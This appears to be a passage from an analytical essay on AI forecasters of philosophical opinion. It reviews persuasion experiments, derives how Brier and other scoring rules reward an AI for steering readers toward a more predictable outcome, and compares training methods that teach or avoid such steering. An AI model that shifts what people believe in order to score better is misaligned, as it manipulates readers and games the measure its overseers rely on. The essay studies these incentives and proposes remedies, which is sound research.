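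Experiments that tell people about a scientific consensus are closer to testing the effect of a published consensus forecast. Researchers tell one group that, for example, 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then compare its beliefs with those of a group that wasn't told. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 such experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The messages raised participants' estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but strengthened participants' own beliefs in the facts by only 0.12. In 2024, Većkalov and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 10,000 participants in 27 countries. Telling people about the climate consensus made their estimates of scientific agreement more accurate, but it moved their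 own beliefs by less than a tenth of a standard deviation and didn't directly increase support for public action.

So people learn what experts think much more readily than they come to agree with them. In the pooled experiments, participants' own beliefs moved about a fifth as far as their estimates of expert agreement. This ratio may overstate the effect of a forecast that philosophers will come to accept T. A layperson has good reason to defer to climate scientists, who have data that she lacks. But nobody has yet read the arguments that future philosophers will have, and many people think it's odd to adopt a moral view merely because others will hold it. The ratio may instead understate the effect, because many participants had already taken a side on climate change, while a reader might have no opinion of her own on an obscure philosophical thesis.

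### Conversations with a persuasive AI

A forecast influences people least when it reaches them as a bare number. An assistant that discusses T with a student can also supply arguments, and the measured effects of such conversations are much larger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a chat unrelated to politics.

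The AI systems moved people about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Members of the public managed 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

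The AI lost its lead only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, this number predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. If later opinion on T depends on how many points someone has heard in its favour, that opinion will be poor evidence about T.

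Most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 of the participants, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. In a separate experiment, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per pound of bonus money, against about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

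These figures imply that an assistant's performative power over such people is at least 14 points immediately after one conversation and at least about 2 points ten months later. They don't give a value for α, because nobody in the experiments saw a forecast and the AI had instructions to argue for one side. The participants were online survey-takers paid to hold a 14-minute conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such attention is hard to get elsewhere. But a student will have far more than one conversation with an assistant over twenty years. The study can't show whether the small lasting effects of a hundred conversations would add up or whether the later conversations would add nothing, and that matters more for the 2046 question than the size of the first effect.

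### Small biases that spread through a population

An AI system can also influence people who never ask it anything, if it edits what others write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the author's voice and meaning. They then used text classifiers to score how strongly each post favoured one side. Google's Gemma 3 shifted a set of Twitter posts in favour of every topic except atheism, which it shifted them against. Models from different companies had broadly similar biases, so competition between them is less likely to cancel out their influence.

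Atheism is one of the few topics in the study that philosophers also argue about. When the researchers asked the models directly for a statement on atheism, the answers were favourable, but when the models edited people's writing on the subject, they moved the text against it. A builder who wants to know how an assistant will affect opinion on T therefore has to examine how it edits other people's writing about T, because its direct answers may differ.

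To find out what happens when such edits accumulate, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of opinion in social networks. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of the opinion she started with, which has weight s, and the opinions that she sees her contacts express. The AI edits those expressed opinions by moving each one a fraction 1 − m of the way towards a fixed point ν. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra contact whose opinion is always ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, the final shift in average opinion is the average shift from a single edit multiplied by

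(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)).

Suppose average opinion is 0.5, ν is 0.7 and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way to ν. A single edit then shifts opinion by 2 points on average. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, the formula multiplies this shift by 1.9, so average opinion rises 3.8 points. If the weight is 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the shift is about 9.5 points. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% used the AI to edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias.

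The study uses real edits but simulated people. Every user who adopts the AI accepts all its edits, and no reader learns to discount polished posts. The largest multiplier comes from a population that cares little about its starting views, which describes philosophers poorly in their own speciality but perhaps fairly well outside it.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of a different loop, in which people learn from an AI system that also learns from them. Each user makes her own noisy observations of some quantity and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and sends the result back. Each user treats the result as independent evidence, even though it already includes her own belief, so confidence grows faster than evidence. If the AI gives each of N − 1 users a trust weight t₁ and each user gives the AI a weight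 t₂, the group settles on a false belief whenever (N − 1)t₁t₂ is greater than 1. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

A consensus forecaster that retrains on current philosophical opinion could get into this loop, because its last forecast will have shaped some of the opinion it learns from. However, the formula makes the danger look more certain than it is. If the trust weights stay fixed, any system with millions of users passes the threshold almost automatically. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less per person as the group behind it grows, so whether a system passes depends on trust levels that nobody has measured. The users in the model also never talk to each other.

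Their simulation has a similar weakness. One hundred agents, all running on the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano, repeatedly consulted an "authority" running on the same model about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In every run the agents converged near one extreme or the other. But the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, so the result isn't evidence that people would trust it as much.

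The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a public website. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches to a newer model that they could test, but other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity in these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users individually and controlled for other factors, all six measures of diversity declined after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

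Qiu and colleagues rightly call this early-stage evidence. They couldn't rule out every other change that happened around the same dates, and the range of subjects people raise with a chatbot doesn't show what they believe. Someone who learns that a chatbot is good at summarising sermons may ask for more of these summaries without becoming more religious.

The lock-in model also assumes a single AI that everyone consults. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, give reasons to expect several. In an earlier experiment that they draw on, Republicans choosing a chatbot leaned towards Grok and Democrats towards Claude, and 71% of people went back to a model they had liked before. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from 90% Republicans.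 The copies then disagreed on 12% to 41% of new survey questions that divide the parties, depending on the model family. In a smaller test, disagreement fell from about 32% to 4% when both copies learned from the whole population.

This study shows that the models' positions shift, but leaves open whether people follow them. The 90/10 split was a stress test, not an estimate of how divided users are. Still, the study suggests that a forecaster of philosophical opinion could fail in a way other than lock-in. Consequentialists might come to rely on a model that forecasts a consequentialist future while their opponents rely on another, and α would then differ between the two camps. Averaging α over the whole profession would hide that difference.

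### From these groups to professional philosophers

None of these experiments recruited professional philosophers as a group, and none showed anyone a forecast of moral opinion. The existing evidence on philosophers concerns other kinds of influence. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral puzzles such as the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several. The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' answers as much as those of other academics, and asking them to reflect didn't reduce these effects. Their training evidently doesn't protect their judgements from irrelevant influences, though a change in wording is easier to miss than an openly labelled forecast.

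Philosophers may also find a forecast more surprising than an outsider would expect. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers to guess the results of the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, and the guesses were often far off (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2014). If readers react to the gap between a forecast and what they expected, as in some versions of case A, even an accurate report of where the profession stands could shift its views.

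The consensus experiments allow a rough guess at α for a forecast that people read as a bare number. Suppose a reader moves her expectation of future agreement halfway towards the forecast, and her own opinion moves a fifth as far as her expectation. A 10-point rise in the forecast then raises support by about 1 point, a slope of 0.1. If the expected share of supporters is 50%, with a standard deviation of five points, each extra point of support raises the chance of a majority by about 8 points, and α is about 0.8. If the expected share is 35%, with the same standard deviation, each extra point raises that chance by less than a tenth of a point, and α is about 0.01. A forecaster would therefore have a lot of influence over the first question and almost none over the second, even if readers responded to both forecasts in the same way. These estimates leave out both the fading that Hackenburg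 and colleagues found and the twenty years of repetition that might offset it.

A builder could replace some of this guesswork with a pilot. She would choose several dozen theses that a survey will cover within two or three years, including some on which opinion is almost evenly split and some on which it is lopsided, and publish forecasts for a random half of them. She would send some departments a single forecast and others a reminder every few months, and collect ratings before the first forecast and at the end. The reminders are worth the extra effort because every experiment so far that followed opinions for months exposed participants to persuasion only once.

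## What scoring rewards when the forecast moves the outcome

A builder who has estimated the influence slope can work out which announcement would get a forecaster the best score, and it is usually not the honest one. Any forecaster can reduce the squared error, (p − q)², but only one with readers can also reduce the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), by announcing a number that makes the outcome easier to predict. That term is 0.25 for an evenly balanced question and 0 for a certain one.

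### The best-scoring forecast in case A

In case A the unread baseline is 30% and readers move part of the way towards the forecast. Write d for the distance between the announcement and the baseline, so that p = 0.30 + d and the real probability is q = 0.30 + αd. The error is then p − q = (1 − α)d, and the uncertainty term is

(0.30 + αd)(0.70 − αd) = 0.21 + 0.4αd − α²d².

Adding the squared error (1 − α)²d² gives the expected loss:

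(1 − 2α)d² + 0.4αd + 0.21.

An honest announcement of 30% has d = 0 and a loss of 0.21. If α is positive, a slightly lower announcement has a smaller loss, because for small d the middle term outweighs the first. When α is below one half, the loss is lowest at d = −0.2α/(1 − 2α), unless that would put the announcement below zero.

| Influence slope α | Best-scoring announcement | Real chance of a yes | Expected loss |
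|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 34.4% | 28.2% | 0.206 |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 0.201 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 12% | 0.120 |

With α = 0.3, announcing 15% instead of 30% adds 0.011 to the loss through error but removes 0.020 by reducing uncertainty. When α is 0.375 or higher, the forecaster scores best by announcing 0%. At α = 0.6, that announcement lowers T's real chance from 30% to 12%. When readers are contrarian, the forecaster scores best by overstating T's chance, because that also makes T less likely to win.

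Of these announcements, only the one at α = 0 is self-consistent. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that attempts to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even if the forecast never becomes accurate.

At α = 0.3, steering would be hard to detect from Brier loss. The steering forecaster's advantage is only 0.009, and distinguishing that from luck would take about 6,000 resolved questions from each of the two forecasters. At α = 0.6, about 70 each would be enough, but someone judging by Brier loss would then conclude that the steering forecaster was the better one. Comparing announced probabilities with how often the events happen takes far fewer questions at α = 0.3. Of 100 independent theses given a 15% chance, about 25 would win, which is too many to attribute to luck.

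### Why scoring favours declaring an open question settled

In case B opinion tips, and the unread baseline is 50%.

| Announcement | Real chance of a yes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6% | 0.076 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 47.8% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0.050 |

The best-scoring forecast is that philosophers are certain to accept T. Announcing it raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 95%, so the forecast is five points too high, but its expected loss is about a fifth of what an honest forecaster would expect if nobody read the forecast. Of the three self-consistent forecasts, 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, while 10% and 90% each have 0.09. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the true belief scores best, a self-consistent forecast that lies between others always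 scores worse than at least one of them. Even a forecaster that announces only accurate forecasts therefore has a reason to avoid the middle one.

This can happen without tipping. The consensus experiments suggested, very roughly, that raising a forecast by 10 points might raise support by 1 point. Suppose the expected share of supporters is 50%, with a standard deviation of five points. Forecasting a 100% chance of a majority instead of 50% then raises the expected share to 55%, which makes a majority 84% likely and lowers the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.16. Forecasting 0% lowers the expected share to 45% and reduces the loss by the same amount. The score rewards the forecaster for picking a side but doesn't favor either one, so an accident of training could decide which thesis it promotes.

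The incentive is also strongest on questions that philosophers would call open, because a lopsided question has little uncertainty left to remove.

### How far the best forecast can be from the truth

The best-scoring forecast satisfies a simple condition. Differentiating the expected Brier loss and setting the result to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function at p. The forecast's error equals the slope times its distance from 50%. In case A with α = 0.3, for example, 0.3 × 0.35 is 0.105, which is the gap between the announced 15% and the real 25.5%. A forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can therefore be both honest and optimal only if it is exactly 50% or if readers don't react to small changes in it.

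Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond the Brier loss. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one and readers dampen the forecaster's influence, yet another forecast scores better. They also prove that if the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being self-consistent, so such a forecast can be honest only by a coincidence like the two above.

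Their general bound on the optimal forecast's error is the slope of f times the steepness of the best achievable score at p, divided by how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting there. Under the Brier loss, the error is at most the steepest slope times the forecast's distance from 50%, so it never exceeds half that slope. If the slope stays below 1, the optimal forecast's distance from the self-consistent forecast is at most the error divided by 1 minus the steepest slope. Case A reaches this limit too, since 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, the 15 points between 15% and 30%.

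As the slope approaches 1, the second bound becomes useless. In one of their examples, the only self-consistent forecast is 80%, but f stays just above the diagonal for every lower forecast, so announcing 0% leaves a real chance of 2.4%. The expected loss is 0.024, against 0.16 for the honest 80%. A forecaster who announces 0% is nearly accurate and has almost eliminated T.

The logarithmic rule, which developers also use to train language models on text, scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, the worst error is about 0.22 times the slope instead of half the slope. In case A with α = 0.3, the best announcement becomes 20.5% and the real chance 27.2%. The rule also gives an infinite penalty for a false claim of certainty, so a forecaster would announce 0% only if a yes had become impossible.

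To find out what errors might be typical, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible outcomes under the Brier loss. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the optimal forecast for 948, dropping the 52 that took more than two minutes to compute. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five real ones, was 0.100. Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives an error of about this size. A quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138. The optimal forecast was on average 0.152 from the self-consistent one.

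These response functions were not modelled on real readers, and they gave forecasts a strong influence on outcomes. The researchers' fitted line implies an average slope of about 0.56. The simulation is therefore good evidence that large influence produces large errors, but it provides little evidence about how often forecasts have such influence.

### Changing the rule

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found a rule that makes the error as small as a builder likes. Leaving out a constant factor, their exponential rule pays

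e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) for a yes and e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) for a no,

where K is a number the builder chooses and a higher score is better. The error of the best forecast is then the slope divided by K, wherever the forecast lies. With α = 0.3 and K = 30, the forecaster in case A announces 31.4% and the real chance is 30.4%. A builder who takes K from their published proof should double it, because the value given there allows an error twice as large as the stated target.

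With K = 30, the rule penalizes a small mistake about a thesis with a 70% chance roughly 160,000 times as heavily as the same mistake about one with a 30% chance. A model trained on such scores would learn a great deal about likely theses and almost nothing about unlikely ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this imbalance is unavoidable. For any rule that guarantees small errors, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for the same mistake grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

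The exponential rule doesn't make the forecaster neutral either. It rewards the highest self-consistent forecast most, so in case B, with K large enough to keep errors within one point, the best announcement is about 91%. If the builder had asked whether most respondents will *not* accept T, the same rule would have rewarded making T's defeat likely, so her choice of wording would help decide the philosophical question.

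With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness. The 2046 survey could easily produce such a question, for instance if the possible results were a majority for T, a majority against T or no majority. Splitting it into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help if one forecaster receives the total score, because the total is itself a proper rule for three outcomes as long as the forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%. However, the error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is small, roughly 0.013 times the slope for gentle slopes, or about 0.004 at a slope of 0.3. The true minimum may be higher, but the theorem doesn't exclude rules that are good enough in practice.

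*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes a different repair, which is to score a forecaster only on an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast p and the probability q that the forecast brought about. This removes the reward for reducing uncertainty about the outcome. For the squared distance, two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast would be enough, because (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − q)².

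The 2046 question has only one yes-or-no outcome, which isn't enough for such an estimate. Splitting the respondents into two random halves would not create a second outcome, because both halves share twenty years of history and will nearly always agree on the answer. The repair suits a forecaster that publishes the same probability for many similar, unrelated questions.

Asking what share of people support a view, rather than whether a majority does, has much of the same effect. If the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the actual share, the expected penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the expected share, plus the variance of the share. With a standard deviation of five percentage points, that variance is 0.0025, so a forecaster could gain at most 0.0025 by making opinion more predictable. If its forecast moves the expected share without changing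 the spread, it gains nothing by steering opinion. It then scores best with a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the expected share it produces.

### Accurate forecasts can still be arbitrary

Even under honest scoring, a forecast can be perfectly accurate and still have nothing to do with what would have happened without it. In *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If he instead adds £1, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Changing the size of the original cheque, or replacing the £1 with a penny, would not alter either answer.

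Tolerating small errors does not solve the problem. If a prediction within £1 counts as correct, so does every prediction from zero to £2 million, including many amounts that the donor would never have given.

The result is so extreme because the donor's reaction has a slope of exactly 1. Suppose that readers in case A behave as before, but publicity from the forecasts adds one percentage point to T's chance, whatever number is announced. The self-consistent forecast then rises from 30% to 31.4% if α is 0.3, to 40% if α is 0.9 and to 80% if α is 0.98. A builder who knows that α is well below 1 can therefore treat a self-consistent forecast as a reasonable estimate of the baseline, provided that readers have no large bias in one direction.

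Armstrong doubts that donors like this exist. He thinks real self-fulfilling predictions, in politics for example, mostly occur where the outcome was already finely balanced. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a smart AI predicts that a profitable company will make nothing next year, the owner may assume it has foreseen a disaster and close the company, which makes the prediction true. A forecast that an obscure thesis will have overwhelming support by 2046 could likewise lead philosophers to look for the argument they assume will win people over. If they found a good one, the agreement would be well founded, even though the forecast caused it.

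### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another way to take influence out of a forecast is to make it conditional, as when climate scientists predict temperatures for a given level of emissions. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition covers every route from the forecast to the outcome. For the 2046 question, the condition would have to cover hiring, publishing, press coverage and whatever else philosophers do after reading the forecast. Even then, ordinary proper scoring rules don't in general reward correct forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes about.

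*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. For them, the best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, so the unit withholds the extra care. If the unit asks for separate forecasts with and without extra care, the predictor scores best by forecasting 90% without it and something higher with it. The unit then withholds the extra care, and the predictor is scored on the outcome that is easier to predict.

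Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and giving each a joint score, which is its own score under a proper rule minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because its rivals' scores rise by the same amount. It gains only by being more accurate than they are. If one forecaster claims that extra care is useless, a rival can report the true 20%, which leads the unit to provide the care, and score higher by being more accurate.

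Hudson proves that a decision-maker who follows the most attractive forecast takes the action she would have chosen had she known the truth. Each forecaster does strictly best by being honest about that action, but may have no reason to be honest about the others. The proof assumes that the scoring rule treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike. Hudson also shows that, among such rules, only zero-sum ones of this form give the guarantee.

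The supporting experiment used a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The researcher deliberately trained models to exploit their influence over a simulated decision-maker. Models trained with ordinary scores became more accurate about whichever action was taken but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off early. With joint scores, accuracy and gains both kept rising. Joint scoring also removed steering that a model had already learned.

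Joint scoring has an advantage even for plain, unconditional forecasts, which Hudson's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose two forecasters announce p₁ and p₂, readers respond to the average as in case A, and each forecaster tries to have a lower Brier loss than the other. The difference between their losses works out as

(1 − α) × [(p₁ − 0.30)² − (p₂ − 0.30)²].

If α is below 1, each forecaster does best by announcing 30%, whatever the other does and however much readers trust them, so a forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating.

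In case B the same contest has a worse result. If both forecasters announce 90%, one can gain by switching to 10%, because the average then falls to 50% and the real chance to 47.8%, which is closer to 10% than to 90%. Neither can gain by switching from 10% to 90%, so both end up at 10%. Their forecasts are accurate, but T's chance has fallen from 50% to 10% only because opinion tips at 60% rather than 40%.

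Hudson's theorem assumes one decision-maker and a finite list of actions. A builder choosing whether to publish a number, an essay or nothing could meet this condition, as could a foundation deciding whether to fund a centre for research on T. The profession as a whole could not, because thousands of people react to a forecast and nobody chooses their reactions from a list. The actions also have to be described in detail. Hudson warns that vague actions leave room for influence, and "publish an essay" doesn't specify what the essay argues.

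The main theorem also assumes that all forecasters know the same true probabilities. Two AI systems trained on the same journals might agree closely about 2046, but they would probably share mistakes, and a joint score does not penalise a mistake that both make. If they disagree, the theorem no longer applies, although in the experiment Hudson obtained similar results with two slightly different versions of one model. No one can score a forecast until the outcome is known, which for the 2046 question takes twenty years.

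The assumption that the decision-maker has preferences about the outcome fits worst here. A hospital rightly prefers that patients survive. A foundation that wanted philosophers to accept T could use joint scoring to get honest forecasts of which grants would bring that about, and then award those grants. The forecasters would have no incentive to steer opinion, but the foundation would be steering it with their help. A builder who wants to learn what philosophers would come to believe through good arguments has to rank the actions by how well they let people reason, and the survey result doesn't measure that.

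## Which training methods teach a model to steer

The Brier loss rewards steering whenever people read the forecasts, but a model learns to steer only if its training exposes it to that reward. This depends mostly on where the outcomes used in training come from.

When a forecast p leads to a real probability f(p), the expected Brier loss changes with p at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − f(p)) comes from the forecast's error. The term f′(p)(1 − 2p) comes from readers' reactions and is zero if nobody reacts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by reducing the error *learning*, and lowering it by changing the outcomes *steering*. In case A with α = 0.3, moving the forecast from 30% to 15% lowers the loss only because publishing the new forecast changes the outcomes. If the outcomes stayed as they were, the loss would rise. A training method that ignores the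 effect of publication therefore never pushes the model towards 15%.

### From old surveys to live results

Suppose a builder has several hundred past survey questions similar to the 2046 question, and 30% of them resolved yes. The model gives a probability for each, and she adjusts its parameters to bring those probabilities closer to the recorded results. The model's forecasts can't change a survey from 2009, so the steering term is zero and the model learns to predict 30%. Other people's forecasts may have influenced the old results, but training doesn't reward the model for that influence.

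Suppose the builder publishes the model's forecasts, waits for the results, fits the model to them and repeats. Each fit takes the latest results as given, even though the previous forecasts helped to produce them, so it only reduces the error. The model stops changing once its forecast is self-consistent. In case B, where opinion tips, the forecast it reaches depends on both luck and the starting point. If she moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards each new result, a forecast of 58% becomes 62% after a yes and 52% after a no. The tipping point is 60%, so a single survey can determine whether later forecasts tend to rise to 90% or fall to 10%.

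In reinforcement learning, the model tries various answers and the builder makes those that earned higher rewards more likely. Suppose that in case A the model announces 20% on some questions and 40% on others. If nobody reads the forecasts, both have an expected loss of 0.22. If people read them and α is 0.3, the loss is 0.202 for the lower forecast and 0.226 for the higher one, so training pushes the forecasts down until the model announces 15%, which has the lowest expected loss. This can happen even if the builder doesn't intend it and the model doesn't know it has readers.

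The table shows where each procedure ends up, assuming many similar questions and a learner that only tries answers close to its current one.

| Training procedure | Case A, α = 0.3 | Case B, starting at 50% | Case B, starting at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting fixed past results | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Repeated refitting to results that followed publication | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning on results that followed publication | 15% | 2% | 100% |

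If T starts at 55%, refitting makes its defeat likely, while reinforcement learning makes its victory likely. The tipping point is 60% under refitting but about 51.5% under reinforcement learning, because above 51.5% the gain from a more predictable outcome outweighs the error.

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to steer only if each answer's reward depends on a result that the answer helped bring about. Developers often generate several answers to the same question and reward each one relative to the group's average. If a builder generates ten forecasts, publishes one and scores all ten against the same survey, the forecast nearest to the result gets the highest reward, and training behaves much like repeated refitting. Training does reward steering if the builder instead shows each forecast to a separate audience and scores it against that audience's later opinion.

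### Substitutes for a result twenty years away

Developers replace their models too often to wait until 2046 to train on the survey result. To get feedback within months, they need a substitute, such as a yearly poll of graduate students, the price on a prediction market (where people bet on events), or a panel of philosophers who rate how plausible each forecast is. Forecasts can influence all of these more quickly than they influence the survey, and often more strongly.

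In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect was about seven times as large immediately after the conversation as it was ten months later, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the slope is 0.3 for a poll taken soon after publication and a seventh of that for the 2046 survey, with a baseline of 30% for both. Reinforcement learning on the poll lowers the forecast to 15%, but the real chance of a yes in 2046 is still about 29%. The model has learned to steer the poll, and its forecast of the survey is 14 points too low.

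Scoring forecasts against a market price can make training worse at correcting mistakes. Suppose the builder penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the later price, and traders move the price 80% of the way from a 30% baseline to the model's forecast. A mistaken forecast of 50% then brings the price to 46%, and the penalty is 0.0016 instead of the 0.04 it would have been had the price stayed at 30%. The model gains nothing by steering, but training does much less to correct the mistake. If traders copied the model exactly, every forecast would score perfectly. If the panel rates each forecast together with a supporting essay, it will tend to reward persuasive essays whether or not the forecasts are right.

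Developers of today's event-forecasting language models mostly train on questions that have already resolved. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual system, which searches for news published before the question's date, reasons about it and gives a probability. Researchers score that probability with the Brier loss or a logarithmic rule. Most of the questions come from prediction markets. Recent studies that added reinforcement learning reported better forecasts. Because the outcomes were already fixed, this use of reinforcement learning belongs in the first row of the table rather than the last.

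However, developers are under pressure to use fresher results, because a language model may have memorized the outcome of any event that predates the end of its training data. Old questions are therefore of limited use for training it. Lee and colleagues suggest using events the model recalls poorly, inventing hypothetical events, and collecting many more questions from markets, public statistics and news. They also want faster cycles of training and evaluation. A company that publishes forecasts all year and adds each month's results to its training data is doing repeated refitting. If it also rewards each published forecast by its result, it is using the method in the last row of the table. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges such systems would raise.

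They also warn that a model can earn rewards on forecasting questions without learning to reason properly. Philosophical opinion usually changes slowly, so a model that always predicts that today's majority view will persist could score well on surveys two years ahead without having learned anything about which arguments will win people over by 2046.

### Selecting models by their results

Developers also train several versions of a model and keep the best one, and this selection can favour steering even if the parameter updates don't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this on very small learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, and an incentive is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent.

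In the first test, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero. The best guess at any single step is zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all randomness from the other at the next step, so the predictor can accept a worse score now to make the task easier later. Predictors trained by ordinary parameter updates almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the predictors often learned to make the task easier, although the measure of success had not changed.

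The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. It did so under ordinary updates but often cooperated under population-based training.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, went wrong without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate just as it received the reward for cooperating one round earlier, and the algorithm credited that reward to the current move. An opinion forecaster could make the same error if it published high forecasts for years and its rewards depended on results that its earlier forecasts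 had raised.

In a simulated news service, showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and affected whether they came back. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner than those trained without it. Above 60% accuracy, they also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more, but below that level they changed both less. An early test on a weak forecaster could therefore miss a problem that appears once the forecaster improves.

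Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its influence. It brought behaviour close to normal in the first two tests but did not work well in the news simulation. A builder of a consensus forecaster would struggle to use it, because there is only one philosophical profession. She could rotate her models among theses, but opinions on one thesis can affect opinions on another, as with free will and moral responsibility.

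These experiments show that selection can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, but the learners were too small to establish how often this would happen with language models. Selection also needs enough results to tell the versions apart. In case A with α = 0.3, steering improves the Brier loss so little that a company comparing two versions on a few hundred theses would choose mostly by luck. At α = 0.6, the company would probably keep the version that steers.

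### Whether a pure predictor would steer anyway

Some AI safety researchers suspect that a capable predictor might steer even if nobody had rewarded it for steering. In Abram Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic, a company builds a machine that can predict almost anything. An intern points out that on some questions, several different predictions would each come true if announced, so the machine's choice of prediction determines what happens. The intern's superior suggests that it could choose at random, but the intern objects that the fate of companies and nations would then depend on chance.

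If a model is trained only on results that its forecasts could not have affected, training never rewards a forecast for its consequences. Some object that a very capable model could still infer from general knowledge that some forecasts fulfil themselves. But predicting that a forecast will move opinion is different from choosing the forecast for that reason, and this kind of training never rewards that choice.

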